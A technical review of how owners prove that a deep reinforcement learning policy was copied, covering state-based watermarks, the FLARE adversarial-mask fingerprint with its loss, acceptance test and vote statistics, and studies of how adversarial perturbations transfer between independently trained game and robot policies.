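A score of 500 is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from just four different states. A DQN policy makes the same choice whenever it receives the same state, so it needs only four right choices to go round the loop indefinitely. A policy that picked one action at random for each state and stuck to it would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting them all right. With a loop of ten states, the chance would be about 1 in 1,000. Behzadan and Hsu recognise that a more complex loop is harder to follow by accident but takes longer to learn.

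Even the short loop lengthened training, and a thief could detect its impossible states and respond to them differently. Behzadan and Hsu suggest using the average score to recognise retrained copies, but did not test any.

### A watermark in ordinary play

Chen and colleagues keep the watermark inside the normal environment. They look for "damage-free states", in which the policy doesn't strongly favor any action and every alternative action still lets the agent finish the episode with a good score. The owner searches by brute force, starting from a random state, trying each alternative action and playing on to the end. If a state fails, the owner discards the whole sequence and starts again.

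The owner then retrains the policy with an extra reward for choosing a different action in these states. Once the policy plays well enough again, the owner runs it from the start of each sequence and records the new states, with the probability of each action, as the watermark.

To test a suspect, the verifier puts it in the first state of a sequence and collects 10,000 actions to estimate its probabilities. If the suspect can't reach the next recorded state, the verifier treats it as unmarked. Otherwise the verifier repeats the process along the sequence and calculates, for each state, the Kullback-Leibler divergence

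d = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a)/q(a))

where p(a) is the recorded probability of action a and q(a) is the suspect's. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The verifier adds up the values in each sequence, averages over the sequences and flags the suspect if the result is at most 0.5.

Measuring divergence solves the problem of random choices. The identical policies that agreed on only 42% of their draws have a divergence of 0, apart from sampling error. A policy that chose evenly among the four actions would have a divergence of 0.30 from the same source in one state and a total of 1.8 over six such states, well above the threshold.

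Chen and colleagues tested the method on a stochastic policy in CartPole and a DQN policy in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. The CartPole watermark had six states. They changed the action only in every second state, because CartPole has just two actions and a policy that took the wrong one every time would drop the pole. They tested 20 marked policies in each task, plus 120 unmarked ones in CartPole and 80 in LunarLander. The owner could include the watermark from the start of training or add it to a finished policy.

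| | CartPole, from the start | CartPole, added later | LunarLander, from the start | LunarLander, added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked policies detected | 96.7% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean policies wrongly flagged | 4.2% | 5.8% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Detected after fine-tuning | 95% | 83% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Detected after compression | 91.5% | 89.2% | 98.3% | 95.8% |

The compression was mild, storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. Fine-tuning lasted 50 episodes in CartPole and 100 in LunarLander. Most marks survived both, which Behzadan and Hsu had not shown for their marks. The false alarms are more worrying. The method flags about one clean CartPole policy in 20, so it can support an accusation but can't prove one.

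Damage-free states protect the owner's agent, but they may also make the watermark easier to lose. The agent can take a different action in these states and still succeed, so the game's reward does not preserve the marked action when a thief retrains the copy. This may help explain the drop from 95% to 83% for watermarks added later in CartPole.

Watermarked policies trained slightly more slowly but still reached the score that counts as solving each task. Testing a six-state CartPole sequence requires 60,000 actions, while a full test with Tekgul and Asokan's ten masks uses 400 perturbed states. The verifier also has to return the agent to chosen states thousands of times. Wang objects in *Security and Ownership Verification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that both watermarks require complete control over the environment's states. Wang instead added universal masks and measured action agreement,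 which was up to 50% higher for copies than for independent policies.

Newer watermarks also depend on many observations. Liu and colleagues pooled 16 complete robot runs to detect every marked policy at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### A few states can describe a policy without revealing its origin

Research on policy evaluation seems to contradict this. In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) tried to predict a policy's return without running the policy. Their method gives the policy a small set of artificial inputs, called probe states, and joins its outputs into one list, from which a second network predicts the return. Training adjusts this network and the probe states together to find the states where the policy's outputs best predict its return. For CartPole, they used 20 probe states with two action probabilities each, giving a list of 40 numbers. They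 call the method network fingerprinting, though it has nothing to do with theft.

Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement by Learning to Identify Few But Crucial States*, found that even fewer states can be enough to copy most of a policy's performance. They recorded the actions of a near-optimal policy for Swimmer, a simulated swimming body, in three learned probe states. They then trained a randomly initialized network to reproduce only those three actions. It achieved a return of 355, compared with 364 for the original. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a network trained the same way on five states achieved a return of 2,200.

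These tasks are unusually favourable. The actions are lists of continuous numbers, such as −0.97 and −0.86, which carry much more information than a choice among four joystick commands. Reaching a return above 2,000 on a harder walking task took at least 50 probe states, and Faccio and colleagues used 200 in their main experiments.

Faccio and colleagues train their probe states to reveal how well a policy performs. Two excellent swimming policies trained independently may respond similarly to these states because both have learned to swim. A verifier needs states on which equally good policies respond differently unless one comes from the other. Faccio and colleagues count it as a strength that their method works across different kinds of network, and it is one for predicting returns. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (Griesbach and D'Eramo, 2024) also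 uses probe states to summarise what a network currently does, not where it came from.

An owner could instead train probe states to distinguish known copies from independent policies, much as Peng and colleagues trained their encoder for classifiers. A policy's actions in those states would then be evidence of descent, but only as far as the training examples represented the policies a verifier would test.

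## How one perturbation is searched for that works on many states

A universal mask has to change a policy's action in states that the owner did not use to compute the mask. Methods for finding such masks came from research on attacks, and FLARE adapts one of them. It adds a penalty for masks that also mislead independent policies, and a test that each mask must pass before the owner keeps it.

### Three attacks that use one mask for a whole game

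The fast gradient sign method, the usual quick attack on a policy, computes a new perturbation for every state. Tekgul and Marchal timed it on Pong at one to two milliseconds, fast enough to keep up with the game. However, it needs the whole state before it can start, and by then the agent has stored the earlier frames in memory, where the attacker would have to overwrite them. An attacker who computes one perturbation in advance can add it to each frame as it arrives.

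Tekgul and Marchal describe three ways to make such a mask. In all three, the attacker has the policy's weights, lets the agent play one episode, and saves every state.

UAP-S builds the mask up gradually (UAP stands for universal adversarial perturbation, and S for state-agnostic):

1. The attacker keeps only the critical states, those in which the policy prefers some actions to others more strongly than it does on average over the episode.
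2. Starting with an empty mask, the attacker goes through these states one at a time. If the mask already changes the policy's action, the attacker moves on.
3. If it doesn't, the attacker finds the smallest addition that changes the action, adds it to the mask and trims any entry that exceeds the limit ε.
4. After each pass through the states, the attacker measures the fooling rate. The search stops at 95%, or after a set number of passes.

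For step 3, the attacker uses an algorithm called DeepFool, which treats the policy's scores as if they changed along a straight slope. Its step is

Δr = (gap / ‖w‖²) · w

where gap is the difference in score between the current action and the rival action whose border is nearest, and w is the direction in which that difference closes fastest. The length of w, written ‖w‖, is the steepness of the slope, so the step has length gap/‖w‖. If the gap is 0.2 and the steepness is 4, the border is about 0.05 away. Real scores don't follow a straight slope, so DeepFool repeats the step until the action changes.

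UAP-O (O for observation-agnostic) works the same way but puts an identical pattern on all four frames of a state, like a smudge on a camera lens. To find the pattern, the attacker averages w over the four frames.

The remaining attack, OSFW(U), is much simpler. Xiao and colleagues had designed an attack that computed a new mask at the start of every episode, which meant freezing the game for several seconds. Tekgul and Marchal compute the mask once, in advance, and reuse it in every later episode:

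r = ε · sign( (1/k) · Σ ∇(−log Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)) )

Here s₁ to s_k are saved states, aᵢ is the action the policy takes in state sᵢ, and Q is the policy's score for that action. The gradient ∇ measures how each pixel affects −log Q, which rises as the action's score falls. The attacker averages the gradients over the k states, keeps only the sign of each entry, and multiplies it by ε. The result is a mask that makes every pixel brighter or darker by ε. If the averages for three pixels are 0.8, −0.02 and 0.3, and ε is 0.01, the mask's entries are 0.01, −0.01 and 0.01.

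| Attack | How the attacker finds the mask | Pattern on the four frames | Time for a DQN policy on Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAP-S | Smallest additions, state by state | Different | 36 seconds |
| UAP-O | Smallest additions, averaged over frames | Identical | 138 seconds |
| OSFW(U) | One averaged gradient | Different | 5 seconds |

Tekgul and Marchal tested the attacks on DQN, A2C and PPO agents in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. At ε = 0.01, all three attacks destroyed the agents' performance, except for the PPO agent in Freeway. Random noise had little effect, so the damage depends on the perturbation's pattern, not just its size.

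The averaging in OSFW(U) works because the states of an Atari game resemble each other, and a change that hurts the policy in one state often hurts it in the next. Photographs have much less in common. On ImageNet, an OSFW(U) mask fooled a classifier on at most 30% of images, compared with 78% for the step-by-step method on which UAP-S is based. Tekgul and Marchal expect OSFW(U) to be less effective in less predictable environments too. FLARE may have the same weakness because it also averages gradients, and the FLARE paper tests it only on Atari games.

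### From sabotage to ownership

Wang, a co-author of the attack study, turned these perturbations into an ownership test in a July 2022 master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, supervised by Asokan. The thesis came before FLARE, although Tekgul and Asokan call FLARE the first fingerprinting method for policies. They thank Wang for working with them on an earlier, alternative approach.

Wang found higher action agreement for copies than for independent policies, but the gap reached 50% only in some cases. When the gap is narrower, a threshold that flags altered copies is more likely to flag independent policies too. None of the three attacks was designed to avoid this problem, since an attacker doesn't care whether a mask also works on other people's agents.

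### A loss with two parts

In FLARE, the owner searches for masks that affect the source policy but not others. The search also requires five independent policies for the same task. Tekgul and Asokan trained theirs with the same network architecture and algorithm as the source, slightly changing only some of the training settings. Policies this similar to the source are probably the most likely to share its weaknesses.

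The owner looks for a mask r that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

L(π_S(s + r), a_S) − 1[a_S = a_i] · L(π_i(s + r), a_i)

where

- π_S is the source policy and π_i is one of the independent policies
- a_S and a_i are the actions they take in the clean state s
- L is the cross-entropy, which here is −ln of the probability that a policy still gives its clean action after the owner adds the mask
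- 1[a_S = a_i] is an indicator, equal to 1 if both policies take the same action in the clean state and 0 if they don't.

The source's part grows as the mask drives the source away from its usual action. The independent policy's part is a penalty that grows as the mask drives that policy away from its own usual action. The owner averages this penalty over the five policies.

Suppose the source and all five independent policies move up in some clean state, and the mask cuts the source's probability of moving up to 0.05. The source's term is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If the independent policies still move up with probability 0.9, the penalty is 0.1 and the total is 2.9. If the mask cuts their probability to 0.05 as well, the penalty is 3.0 and the total is zero. If it misleads one of the five, the total is still 2.3, because the penalty is averaged over all five policies.

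This loss doesn't always penalize a perturbed state that misleads the source and an independent policy in the same way, although Tekgul and Asokan write that it ensures this cannot happen. For example, if the source would normally move up and an independent policy would stay still, the mask could make both move down. The indicator would be 0 because their clean actions differ, so there would be no penalty.

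The loss can also penalise a harmless mask. Suppose both policies would normally move up, and the mask makes the source move down and the independent policy stay still. The two policies now disagree on that state, but the loss still applies the full penalty. Action agreement would be a better target, but it changes in jumps, so a gradient-based search can't optimise it directly. The loss steers the search in roughly the right direction, and the owner then measures actual agreement before accepting a mask.

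### Turning the gradient into a mask

The owner runs the source policy for one episode and saves the states. For each candidate mask, the owner picks 100 of these states at random and averages the gradient of the loss over them. Averaging mostly cancels directions that would mislead the source in only a few states and keeps those that work in many. The penalty subtracts directions that would also mislead the independent policies. For a DQN source, the owner computes gradients through the network that scores the actions, and for A2C and PPO through the network that chooses them.

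Tekgul and Asokan describe the last step only in words, as similar to the fast gradient sign method and as using the maximum perturbation ε. This corresponds to the final step of OSFW(U), in which the mask is ε times the sign of the averaged gradient g:

r = ε · sign(g)

They chose ε = 0.05 after trying a grid of values. A larger ε makes the mask more effective against the source policy but also more likely to affect other policies. This value is five times the ε at which Tekgul and Marchal's attacks ruined the performance of nearly every agent. A fingerprint needs the extra strength because it has to work on copies that a thief has retrained. The verifier limits the damage by applying the mask only briefly.

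Different samples of states give different masks. An episode of Pong has about 2,000 states, so an owner could never try every possible sample of 100. The masks may still be similar, because the average gradient over each sample estimates the mean gradient over the whole episode, even though two samples share only about five states on average.

Tekgul and Asokan also tried replacing the averaged gradient with the step-by-step method behind UAP-S. This method stops as soon as the state crosses the nearest border, so it usually produces a mask smaller than ε. As a result, it failed on the DQN policy for MsPacman, where no mask within the limit of 0.05 worked and larger ones also misled independent policies. For the other five source policies, the masks identified unaltered copies without flagging independent policies as stolen.

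These smaller masks worked less well than FLARE's on retrained copies of a policy. With the smaller mask, a fine-tuned copy of the Pong DQN policy took the same action as its source on only 12% of the states where the mask fooled the source, even counting only states where the two had agreed without the mask. With FLARE's masks, the figure was 92%. The difference was much smaller for the MsPacman A2C policy, at 53% with the smaller mask and 64% with FLARE's. Cao and colleagues found the same problem with image fingerprints close to the decision boundary when they varied the distance from it.

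A policy can choose different actions for two game screens that look almost the same, because it has learned to treat them as different moments in a sequence of play. Tekgul and Asokan also suggest that FLARE's larger step moves the state to one that looks similar but belongs to a distant moment, and that light retraining preserves this overall structure. They did not test this separately from the simpler explanation that a larger step leaves more room for the border to move.

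### Which masks the owner keeps

The owner tests each candidate on a whole episode played by the source. According to Tekgul and Asokan's conference slides, this is a different episode from the one that supplied the 100 states, so a mask can't pass merely because it suits the states that produced it. The owner adds the mask to every state, records what the source and the five independent policies do, and calculates the non-transferability score:

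score = fooling rate × max(1 − agreementᵢ)

The fooling rate is the source policy's, and agreementᵢ is how often the source policy and independent policy i choose the same action during the episode. The owner keeps the mask if the fooling rate is at least 0.8 and the score is at least 0.7.

Because the score is a product, a mask that fools the source more often may agree more with the independent policies:

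| Fooling rate on the source | Disagreement needed | Highest agreement allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 0.90 | 0.778 | 0.222 |
| 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.300 |

Tekgul and Asokan give 0.125 as the limit and note that this is well below the 0.25 expected by chance. The limit is 0.125 only at the lowest permitted fooling rate, and it rises above 0.25 once a mask fools the source on more than about 93% of states.

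The more serious weakness is that the formula takes the maximum of 1 − agreement. That value comes from the independent policy that agrees least with the source, so one dissimilar policy is enough for the mask to pass. Suppose a mask has a fooling rate of 0.9 and the source's agreement with the five independent policies is 0.10, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.80.

| Rule for combining the five policies | Disagreement used | Score | Result |
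|---|---|---|---|
| Least similar policy (published rule) | 0.90 | 0.81 | Accepted |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.39 | Rejected |
| Most similar policy (worst case) | 0.20 | 0.18 | Rejected |

On these figures, the published rule accepts a mask that would usually count as evidence of theft against four of the five innocent policies. A worst-case rule would be much better, since the owner wants to avoid accusing anyone who trained their policy independently.

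The maximum is unlikely to be a misprint, because it also appears in the slides and the paper's appendix derives the limit of 0.125 from the lowest agreement among the independent policies. But one remark in the same appendix fits a stricter rule better. Tekgul and Asokan explain that finding masks for the A2C policy in MsPacman took unusually long because agreement with some of the independent policies was high. Under the published formula, a mask could still pass despite this, as long as agreement with one of them was low.

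The final masks were better than the rule requires. Average agreement with independent policies was below 0.5 for every source, and a source rarely had even one or two masks that reached 0.5 against one of these policies. The penalty in the loss, which includes all five policies, probably contributed more to this than the acceptance test did. An owner who adopts the method could replace the maximum in the test with a minimum, but this would reject more candidates.

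### What the search costs

The owner repeats the search until ten masks have passed, or gives up after 1,000 episodes. Tekgul and Asokan never came close to that limit:

| Source policy | Episodes needed for ten masks | Share of candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | 34 | 29% |
| Pong, DQN | 46 | 22% |
| Pong, PPO | 14 | 71% |
| MsPacman, A2C | 110 | 9% |
| MsPacman, DQN | 38 | 26% |
| MsPacman, PPO | 10 | 100% |

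Playing up to 110 episodes takes little compute compared with training a policy. Most of the compute goes into the independent policies, because the owner has to train five more agents to protect one. Tekgul and Asokan trained thirty for their six source policies. The conferrable image fingerprints of Lukas and colleagues need 36 extra models, half of them copies of the source. FLARE saves effort by using no copies in its search, but its loss therefore doesn't favor masks that still work after a thief alters the stolen policy, and it relies on the large ε for that.

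Tekgul and Asokan chose ten masks after trying different numbers. About five were enough for high agreement, but with too few, an innocent policy is more likely to react like the source to most of them by chance. They warn that adding many masks could lower agreement with altered copies, because some masks work less well on those copies. But more masks would give a more precise estimate of the average agreement, and there is no obvious reason why masks found later should be worse than earlier ones.

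### Adding the masks to a suspect's game

The verifier receives the ten masks and proceeds as follows:

1. The suspect plays one ordinary episode, and the verifier counts its states.
2. The verifier chooses a random starting point that leaves room for a window of 40 states.
3. The suspect plays a new episode. The verifier adds the first mask to the 40 states in the window and leaves the rest of the game alone.
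4. The source policy receives the same 40 perturbed states, and the verifier calculates action agreement.
5. If agreement is at least 0.5, meaning at least 20 matches out of 40, the mask counts as one vote for "stolen". Otherwise it counts as a vote for "independent".
6. The verifier repeats steps 2 to 5 with the other nine masks, using a new episode for each.

The verdict is "stolen" only if those votes form a strict majority, which means at least six of the ten masks. The verifier also reports the average agreement over all ten masks as a measure of confidence.

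The whole test takes eleven episodes and 400 perturbed states, about 2% of the states in the Pong episodes that contain a mask and 4% to 5% in MsPacman. (The slides give a window of up to 100 states, but the paper's total of 400 fits a window of 40.)

Tekgul and Asokan compared the votes of individual masks at different thresholds and found that the best threshold was 0.5 for Pong and 0.68 for MsPacman. They used 0.5 for both games and recommend repeating this analysis for each new environment. They made the comparison on their own source policies, some of their independent policies and some of their fine-tuned copies, so an owner with different policies might arrive at another value.

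*IrisFP* (2026), a scheme for image classifiers, sets a separate threshold for each fingerprint, which is a small group of images. The verifier calculates the share of the group on which the suspect gives the expected labels, compares it with that group's threshold, and averages the yes-or-no results over all groups. FLARE could easily use separate thresholds too. A mask that often misleads independent policies could then count against a suspect only if agreement reached, say, 0.8, but the owner would need enough independent policies to set ten thresholds reliably.

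### Why 40 states count for about one

The earlier comparison of two separately trained A2C policies on Pong allows an estimate of how much a window is worth. For n independent states with a matching probability of p, the variance of the agreement would be p(1 − p)/n. With that comparison's average of 0.45 and standard deviation of 0.47, solving for n gives

n = 0.45 × 0.55 / 0.47² ≈ 1.1

By this measure, a window of 40 states contained about as much information as a single independent one. (The masks in that comparison came from a simplified search without the penalty for misleading independent policies, but the problem of neighbouring states is the same.)

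The way a mask acts may also be a cause, besides the overlap between neighbouring states. In Tekgul and Asokan's diagram of the method, the mask pushes states with different usual actions towards one common action. Suppose the source always moves down under a certain mask. If the same mask makes an independent policy always move down too, the two agree on all 40 states, and if it makes that policy always stay still, they agree on none. The verifier can tell from the first state or two whether they will agree on the rest.

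This also explains how a mask can pass the acceptance test and still produce a false vote. The test measures agreement over an entire episode, while the verifier checks only one short window. In a Pong episode of 2,000 states, agreement of 0.125 means 250 matches. A 40-state window contains about five matches if they are spread evenly, but 40 if they are consecutive and the window falls within that run.

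A longer window would not help much. When Tekgul and Asokan lengthened it for the Pong DQN policy, agreement hardly changed but the agent's return fell steadily. They concluded that 40 states, or even fewer, would be enough. Several short windows at different points in a game would probably give more information than one long window with the same total number of perturbed states.

### What a majority of ten is worth

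Since each window counts for little more than one observation, the strength of the verdict depends on the vote. If the ten votes are independent of one another, the binomial formula gives the chance of at least six votes for "stolen":

| Chance that one mask votes "stolen" | Chance of six or more out of ten |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 4.7% |
| 0.4 | 17% |
| 0.6 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 97% |
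| 0.9 | 99.8% |

A majority vote over the ten masks is therefore more reliable than a single mask. If each mask wrongly flags an independent policy as stolen 20% of the time, the vote does so in about one case in 160. If each mask correctly flags an altered copy 80% of the time, the vote flags 97% of such copies. The vote is much less useful for heavily altered copies. If each mask flags these only 60% of the time, the vote misses more than a third of them.

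The votes may well not be independent. All ten masks exploit the same source policy, come from the same saved episode and have passed a test against the same five independent policies. If a suspect shares the weakness that one mask exploits, it is more likely to share the others. Using a new episode and a random starting point for each mask removes some of the dependence, since the ten windows cover different moments of play, but every vote still comes from the same suspect policy.

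A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 80% of independent policies differ clearly from the source, and each mask wrongly flags them as stolen 5% of the time. The other 20% resemble the source, and each mask wrongly flags them 80% of the time. On average a mask is still wrong 20% of the time, as in the second row of the table. But the vote now wrongly flags 97% of the policies that resemble the source, or 19% of all independent policies. That is 30 times the rate the binomial formula predicts.

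More masks from the same search would not protect an independent policy that resembles the source, because they would make a false accusation even more certain. A vote of ten to nothing shows that the suspect reacts like the source, but not how many independent policies would do the same. The sample size for estimating the false-accusation rate is the number of independent policies tested, so the verifier would do better to test the ten masks on more of them, as Tekgul and Asokan allow when there is doubt about a fingerprint.

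### Since FLARE

FLARE appears to have had no direct successor by late 2026. Research on adversarial fingerprints has continued mainly for classifiers, as in *IrisFP* and the work of Yang and colleagues. Newer methods for proving who owns a policy are mostly watermarks.

Amir and colleagues designed a video-based watermark that uses the randomness in a policy's actions to hide a signal at chosen frequencies in the robot's movements. They prove that the overall distribution of actions stays the same, and they detected the signal in motion-capture data and ordinary video, with both simulated and real robots.

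In their work on watermarking robot policies, Liu and colleagues assume a weaker thief than FLARE does. Their thief is a reseller who can forward the service or process its output, but can't retrain the policy or replace the component that carries the mark. They also test fine-tuned and pruned versions, but treat these as variants released by the owner. FLARE's thief has the weights and can retrain them, so success against one kind of thief is weak evidence of success against the other.

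*Watermarking Game-Playing Agents in Perfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (2026) is about agents for games such as chess, where a watermark could also expose players who secretly use a program online. It cites evidence that watermarks remain detectable in models trained on a marked model's output. Tekgul and Asokan left this kind of theft for future work.

Tekgul and Asokan suggested a different kind of fingerprint. Policies often perform worse when their environment changes in natural ways, so a verifier could look for a change that makes the source policy and its copies fail in the same way while other policies keep working. This test would not require adding computed noise to the screen, but the owner would still have to find changes that affect independent policies differently from the source.

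## How often adversarial states carry over between independently trained policies

FLARE needs masks that change the source policy's action without steering independent policies to the same new action. Whether such masks exist for a task depends on how much separately trained policies share weaknesses. Researchers who study attacks have measured something close to this since 2017, because an attacker without a policy's weights can train a substitute, compute perturbations on it and try them on the target. They found that perturbations often transfer, sometimes between different games. However, most of them measured how much return the target lost, while a fingerprint test compares actions.

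### A changed action and a matching action

A perturbation computed on one policy transfers if it also changes another policy's action. The fingerprint test also requires both policies to take the same action after the perturbation. In an invented example, a mask changes the source policy's action in all five states.

| State | Source, clean | Source, perturbed | Independent, clean | Independent, perturbed |
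|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | down | up | stay |
| 2 | stay | down | stay | up |
| 3 | up | down | up | stay |
| 4 | stay | down | up | down |
| 5 | up | down | down | stay |

The mask also changes the independent policy's action in every state, so transfer is at its maximum. But the two perturbed policies take the same action only in state 4, so action agreement is 0.2 and the verifier would count this mask as a vote for "independent".

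If the two policies choose the same action in every clean state and the mask always changes the source's action, then

agreement = T × q

where T is the share of states in which the mask changes the independent policy's action, and q is the share of those changes that land on the source's new action. With four actions, a policy that leaves its usual one has three others to choose from, so q would be 1/3 if the choice were random. Even with T = 1, agreement would then be only 0.33, below FLARE's threshold of 0.5. In CartPole, which has two actions, q must be 1, and every transferred perturbation produces a match. Masks that single out one policy are therefore harder to find in tasks with few actions.

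Agreement can also be high without any transfer, if the mask forces the source into an action that the independent policy already prefers.

Researchers who study image classifiers routinely distinguish between perturbed images that push another classifier into the attacker's chosen class and those that merely fool it. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) notes that the first outcome is far less common, and *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports the same. The gap is probably smaller for game-playing policies, because ImageNet has 1,000 labels and Pong has a handful of actions.

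Lost return is a poor measure of either quantity. A Pong agent can lose every point by making a few wrong moves as the ball arrives, but in most other frames, changing its action doesn't affect the score.

### The first measurements on Atari games

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, measured transfer by counting affected states rather than lost points. They trained a DQN on their own three-action version of Pong and took 100 states from its experience memory, the stored past play it learns from. For each state, they computed a perturbation aimed at a random action other than the one the network preferred. They then trained another network of similar design on the same memory. More than 70% of the perturbations also affected this network.

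That figure probably overstates transfer between truly independent policies, since a competitor's policy would learn from its own play. The agent was also weak, winning only about half its games after the usual 16 hours of training. Behzadan and Munir do not report whether the other network took the action the perturbation targeted. Agreement would be about 0.35 if its changed actions were split evenly between the two alternatives, and 0.7 if they all matched. Under FLARE's threshold, the lower value would clear an innocent policy and the higher would count against it.

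Huang and colleagues ran a broader comparison in the same year, on Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command. They used DQN, A3C (a relative of A2C) and TRPO (a forerunner of PPO), trained five policies for each game and algorithm, and kept up to three of the best. Perturbations did the most damage to the policy they came from, less to policies trained with the same algorithm, and least to policies trained with a different one. Even across algorithms, perturbations cut the return substantially on most games, especially when they were larger.

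For most combinations of game and algorithm, perturbations made under an l1 limit worked nearly as well across algorithms as on the original policy. This limit caps the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, so the attack alters a few pixels a lot. In one Pong example, it drew a fake ball below the real one. A fake ball would probably mislead any competent player in the same way, which makes it useless as a fingerprint. FLARE's limit of 0.05 per pixel rules out such large changes to individual pixels.

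In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) tested DQN and PPO agents on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. They found that small random noise alone hurt ordinary agents, so some of the damage in earlier studies may have come from general fragility. To remove this effect, they trained their agents on noisy frames. Tekgul and Marchal later found that noise did little harm to their own agents.

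Perturbations from a separately trained agent still reduced the hardened agents' return. So did perturbations from models built for other purposes, including one that only predicted the next frame of the game. On Breakout, this model's perturbations did about as much harm as those from the separately trained agent. For perturbations to transfer, the models evidently need only rely on similar parts of the screen, not share a policy.

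Perturbations from a network trained to imitate the target reduced return about as much as those from the separately trained agent. Lost return therefore did not distinguish the imitation from the independent agent, although the two models' actions under perturbation might have.

Inkawhich and colleagues found that refining a perturbation over several steps did not make it transfer better than the one-step method, contrary to their expectation. They suspect that the refined perturbations fit the model they came from too closely. Although this hinders attackers, an owner who wants a fingerprint can exploit it.

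### Weak directions shared between games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) poses the most serious challenge to fingerprinting. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of a task such as a game. Korkmaz took one random state, computed a small perturbation that changed a DQN-type policy's action there, and added it to every state of a different episode. In a harder version, the perturbation came from a policy trained on a different game.

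The table gives the impact on return, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (the worst possible play), with random noise of the same size for comparison.

| Game played | Perturbation from the same game | Perturbation from another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| RoadRunner | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| BankHeist | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| JamesBond | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
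| TimePilot | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

In JamesBond, a perturbation from another game did more damage than one from JamesBond itself. Adversarial training gave only partial protection. Perturbations computed on ordinary policies had an impact of 1.0 on an adversarially trained policy for Pong, 0.76 for BankHeist and 0.40 for RoadRunner. Perturbations from a different game had impacts of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.55. Korkmaz concludes that these weak directions belong to the games rather than to particular policies. If that were true of every weak direction, a fingerprint could identify the game a policy plays but not where the policy came from.

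Korkmaz computed the perturbations behind the table with a method that favours changes concentrated in fewer pixels, and the results depend on that choice. With the Carlini-Wagner attack instead, perturbations from another game still had an impact above 0.9 in Pong and RoadRunner, but only 0.30 in JamesBond and less than 0.04 in the other three games, which is no more than random noise had. Together with the l1 results from Huang and colleagues, this suggests that concentrated changes transfer more readily than diffuse ones. FLARE's masks are diffuse, since they change nearly every pixel by the same small amount.

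Korkmaz also recorded which actions the perturbed policies took. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed actions moved to one particular action, compared with 38% in BankHeist, 35% in JamesBond and 19% in TimePilot. This concentration could lead to false accusations if independent policies tend to switch to the same action. Suppose two independent CrazyClimber policies did so under some mask, and each chose that action in 71% of states, independently of the other. They would both choose it in just over half of states (0.71²), which is enough for a vote of "stolen". The same calculation for TimePilot gives less than 4%. Korkmaz did not test whether independent policies switch to the same action, so these figures show only what would happen if they did.

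### Measurements on robots

Transfer can also be lopsided. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) searched for small changes to a simulated robot's physical state, such as its joint positions, that would make it fall over or break another safety rule. They then started the same robot from those states under policies trained with other algorithms.

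For Hopper, the one-legged robot, 98% of the states that defeated a PPO policy also defeated an A2C policy, but only 13% of those that defeated the A2C policy also defeated the PPO policy. For the four-legged Ant, more than 78% of the states that defeated one policy defeated every other policy tested. States generally carried over less often for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

General fragility may explain part of the imbalance. Random changes to Hopper's state made the A2C policy fail about three times as often as the PPO policy, and a policy that falls easily will fall in many of the states where others fail. Some states may also be impossible for any policy to recover from. These experiments changed the robot's real position instead of what it observed, and measured how often policies failed instead of how often their actions matched, so they provide little evidence of how often FLARE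 would wrongly flag independent policies as stolen. They do show that an owner has to measure transfer in the direction the test uses, from the source to the independent policy.

*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tested newer kinds of robot policy that learn from recorded demonstrations. It computed universal perturbations for policies trained with one algorithm and applied them to policies trained on the same task with another. On Lift, a simple task in which most policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, the perturbations transferred weakly. On the harder Can and Square tasks, success often fell by a larger proportion, but the policies were less reliable on these tasks to begin with, so the larger drops may again reflect fragility.

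Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide the newest measurement in *ARB4WM*. They studied four agents of the Dreamer family, which learn a compressed model of their environment and train on imagined sequences of events. On Reacher Easy, in which a simulated arm moves to a target, they computed perturbations on each agent and tested them on the other three. The average drop in score ranged from about 0.55 to 0.77, depending on which agent the perturbations came from. For perturbations from the same agent, the drop hardly varied across the other three.

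Those drops look large partly because Zhang and colleagues averaged them over perturbation limits of up to 0.16, about three times FLARE's. They also measured each drop from the maximum score of 1,000 instead of the agent's own unperturbed score, so it includes points the agent would have missed anyway. Attacks transferred best when they targeted the agent's estimate of future reward or its certainty about what to do, and worst when they targeted the consistency of its internal model, which suggests that internal models differ more from one agent to another than those other parts do.

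Transfer in the sense that matters to an attacker is clearly common, but none of these studies reports how often two independent policies take the same wrong action. A fingerprint's owner needs that rate, and it has to come from tests of fingerprinting itself.

### Do shared weaknesses rule out fingerprints?

There are theoretical reasons to expect some sharing. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves that, when a smooth function generates the images from random numbers, two classifiers that rarely disagree must share adversarial perturbations. If they disagree on at most a share δ of the images, a shared perturbation exists for at least

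1 − c − 2δ

of them, where c shrinks as the permitted perturbation grows. Two classifiers that disagree on 5% of images lose only 10 percentage points from this guarantee. Once they disagree on half, the guarantee is empty.

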